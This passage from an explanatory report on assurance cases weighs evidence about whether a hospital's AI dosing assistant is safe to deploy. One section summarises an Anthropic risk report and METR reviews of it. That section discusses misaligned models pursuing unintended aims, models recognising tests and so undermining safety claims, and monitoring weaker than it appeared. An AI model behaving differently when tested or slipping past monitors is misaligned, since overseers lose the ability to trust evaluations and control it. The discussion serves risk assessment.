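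A prior that is pessimistic for one claim may not be pessimistic for another. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) derive the worst case for a different claim: that the software will handle its next m tasks without a failure. With the hospital's 80% belief and 3,000 answers without a failure, their formula gives at least an 88% chance that the next 1,000 answers will contain no failure. The worst case now puts the remaining 20% of the belief at a failure rate of about one in 2,400, so the hospital has to repeat the calculation for each claim.

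Salako and Muhammad also point to earlier results in which small departures from independence had a large effect. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), a long run of successes can even increase an assessor's doubts when the earlier evidence is weak, because a mediocre system would also produce such a run if the test cases were near-copies of each other. The paper therefore advises assessors to have enough other evidence before they start this kind of testing.

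### Counting the same evidence twice

Treating evidence from the same source as independent can create unjustified confidence. Suppose the hospital is initially 50% sure that the assistant's failure rate is at most one in 10,000, and then learns of 1,000 test answers with no failures. By the method above, it can be 71% sure that the rate is at most one in 1,000. If a supplier's brochure and a consultant's report describe the same 1,000 answers, and the hospital counts them and the original report as three separate tests, its confidence rises to 94%.

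Weaknesses shared by two tests are harder to spot than repeated data. A benchmark and a shadow deployment may use different questions but the same pharmacists. If none of them knows about a recent change to a label, they will miss the same errors in both tests. For each piece of evidence, the hospital should record who collected the cases, who judged them, and which version and reference texts they used. The more these differ between two results, the more confidence the second result adds.

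### How METR tested Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes an argument of this kind about a more extreme risk than wrong medical advice, and outsiders have recently reviewed it. The report argues that misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers didn't intend, are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. It divides the argument into eight claims, some with several parts, and argues separately about threats that people could reverse and threats they couldn't.

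Several reasons can justify a stronger conclusion than any one of them, but only if they don't all fail together. For example, Anthropic concludes that severe and pervasive misalignment that it hasn't detected is "very unlikely". It supports this with four claims, in each of which it rates such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". A model that recognises when it is being tested could undermine more than one of these claims.

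METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published its review in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. This difference matters for the next decision because an argument based on limited capabilities no longer holds when a more capable model arrives, while one based on good safeguards might.

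They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore probably have trusted the argument too much.

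The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered another part of the argument with much more access to private data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This time, Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything.

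Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk of auditing, because AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders can clearly verify or refute. METR's reviews are a partial counterexample, since METR found specific weaknesses in an argument with numbered claims. But nobody can check a claim that something is "somewhat unlikely" against data as they could check a claimed failure rate of one in 1,000 answers.

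### Bias and false precision

People who write assurance cases usually want the system to pass. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) accepts that this creates a risk of confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence in favour of what one already believes. For example, a developer might choose test questions the system is likely to answer well, or stop looking for defeaters once the case seems convincing.

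Outside reviewers can help, but they usually get involved late and only occasionally. Assurance 2.0 therefore also has assessors look for defeaters throughout, and write a countercase arguing that the main claim is false. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a trial, in which the defence and prosecution are both biased but in opposite directions. They cite an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. One reviewer said they found it partly because they were not strongly inclined to confirm that the system was safe.

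Having two biased sides argue doesn't guarantee a fair result, especially if one has more information. The bank guidance gives a better test of whether a challenge is serious, which is whether the challengers have expertise, independence, and enough standing in the organisation to get things changed. A hospital that lets its supplier write the case could give the model's raw answers to a pharmacist from another hospital and pay her whether or not she finds a fault.

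Critics also object that numerical confidence can look more rigorous than it is, and *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can manipulate confidence measures to create this impression. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes one such measure, the number of resolved doubts out of the total. A team could raise it from 8 out of 10 to 18 out of 20 by adding and resolving ten trivial doubts, without resolving the two serious doubts that remained. *Defeater Cards* recommends recording the reason for dismissing each doubt so that reviewers can check it.

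Barrett and colleagues tried to make estimates more consistent by having LLMs play a panel of experts. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce but not necessarily more accurate.

The value-of-information example has the same weakness. The check beat the study when the chance of an unsound assistant was 20%, but above 21% the study alone is worth more. Nobody can estimate the chance that precisely. The best reply is to try a range of estimates and look for a decision that holds across it:

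| Chance that the assistant is unsound | Deploy now | Check only | Study only | Check, then study if it passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 60 | 62.5 | 45 | 43 |
| 20% | 20 | 32 | 30 | 31 |
| 30% | −20 | 1.5 | 15 | 19 |

The best plan starts with the check in all three rows, so the hospital can run it now and decide about the study afterwards. Rough numbers are helpful when used this way, even though none of them is reliable on its own.

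### When the answer is not to deploy

A hospital should not deploy a system under any of these conditions:

- The tests show a rate of severe failures above the limit, and the developers can't reduce it.
- A severe failure would be hidden or irreversible, and no affordable test can show that it is rare enough.
- The safety argument depends on something that only the supplier can check, such as whether the model has changed, and the supplier won't provide evidence or accept a contract that covers it.
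- Nobody has both the authority and the means to stop the system quickly.
- A safer alternative does the job nearly as well. For example, a short program that applies the label's limits might answer most dosing questions without an LLM.

A hospital shouldn't treat a lack of evidence as evidence of safety, but refusing to deploy can also cause harm. The example gave refusal a value of 0, which assumes that patients have an adequate alternative. If they can't reach a pharmacist at night and guess their doses instead, refusal might be worth −50. With a loss of 400 from an unsound system, even deploying without a test would then be better than refusing, provided that severe failures stayed within the limit.

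The hospital can often make a narrower claim and collect enough evidence to support it. It could restrict the assistant to adults who confirm that they have no liver disease and take no other medicines, and send everyone else to a pharmacist. It would then have to test whether patients report these facts correctly. If many don't, the narrower claim fails too, and the assistant should stay in shadow deployment.
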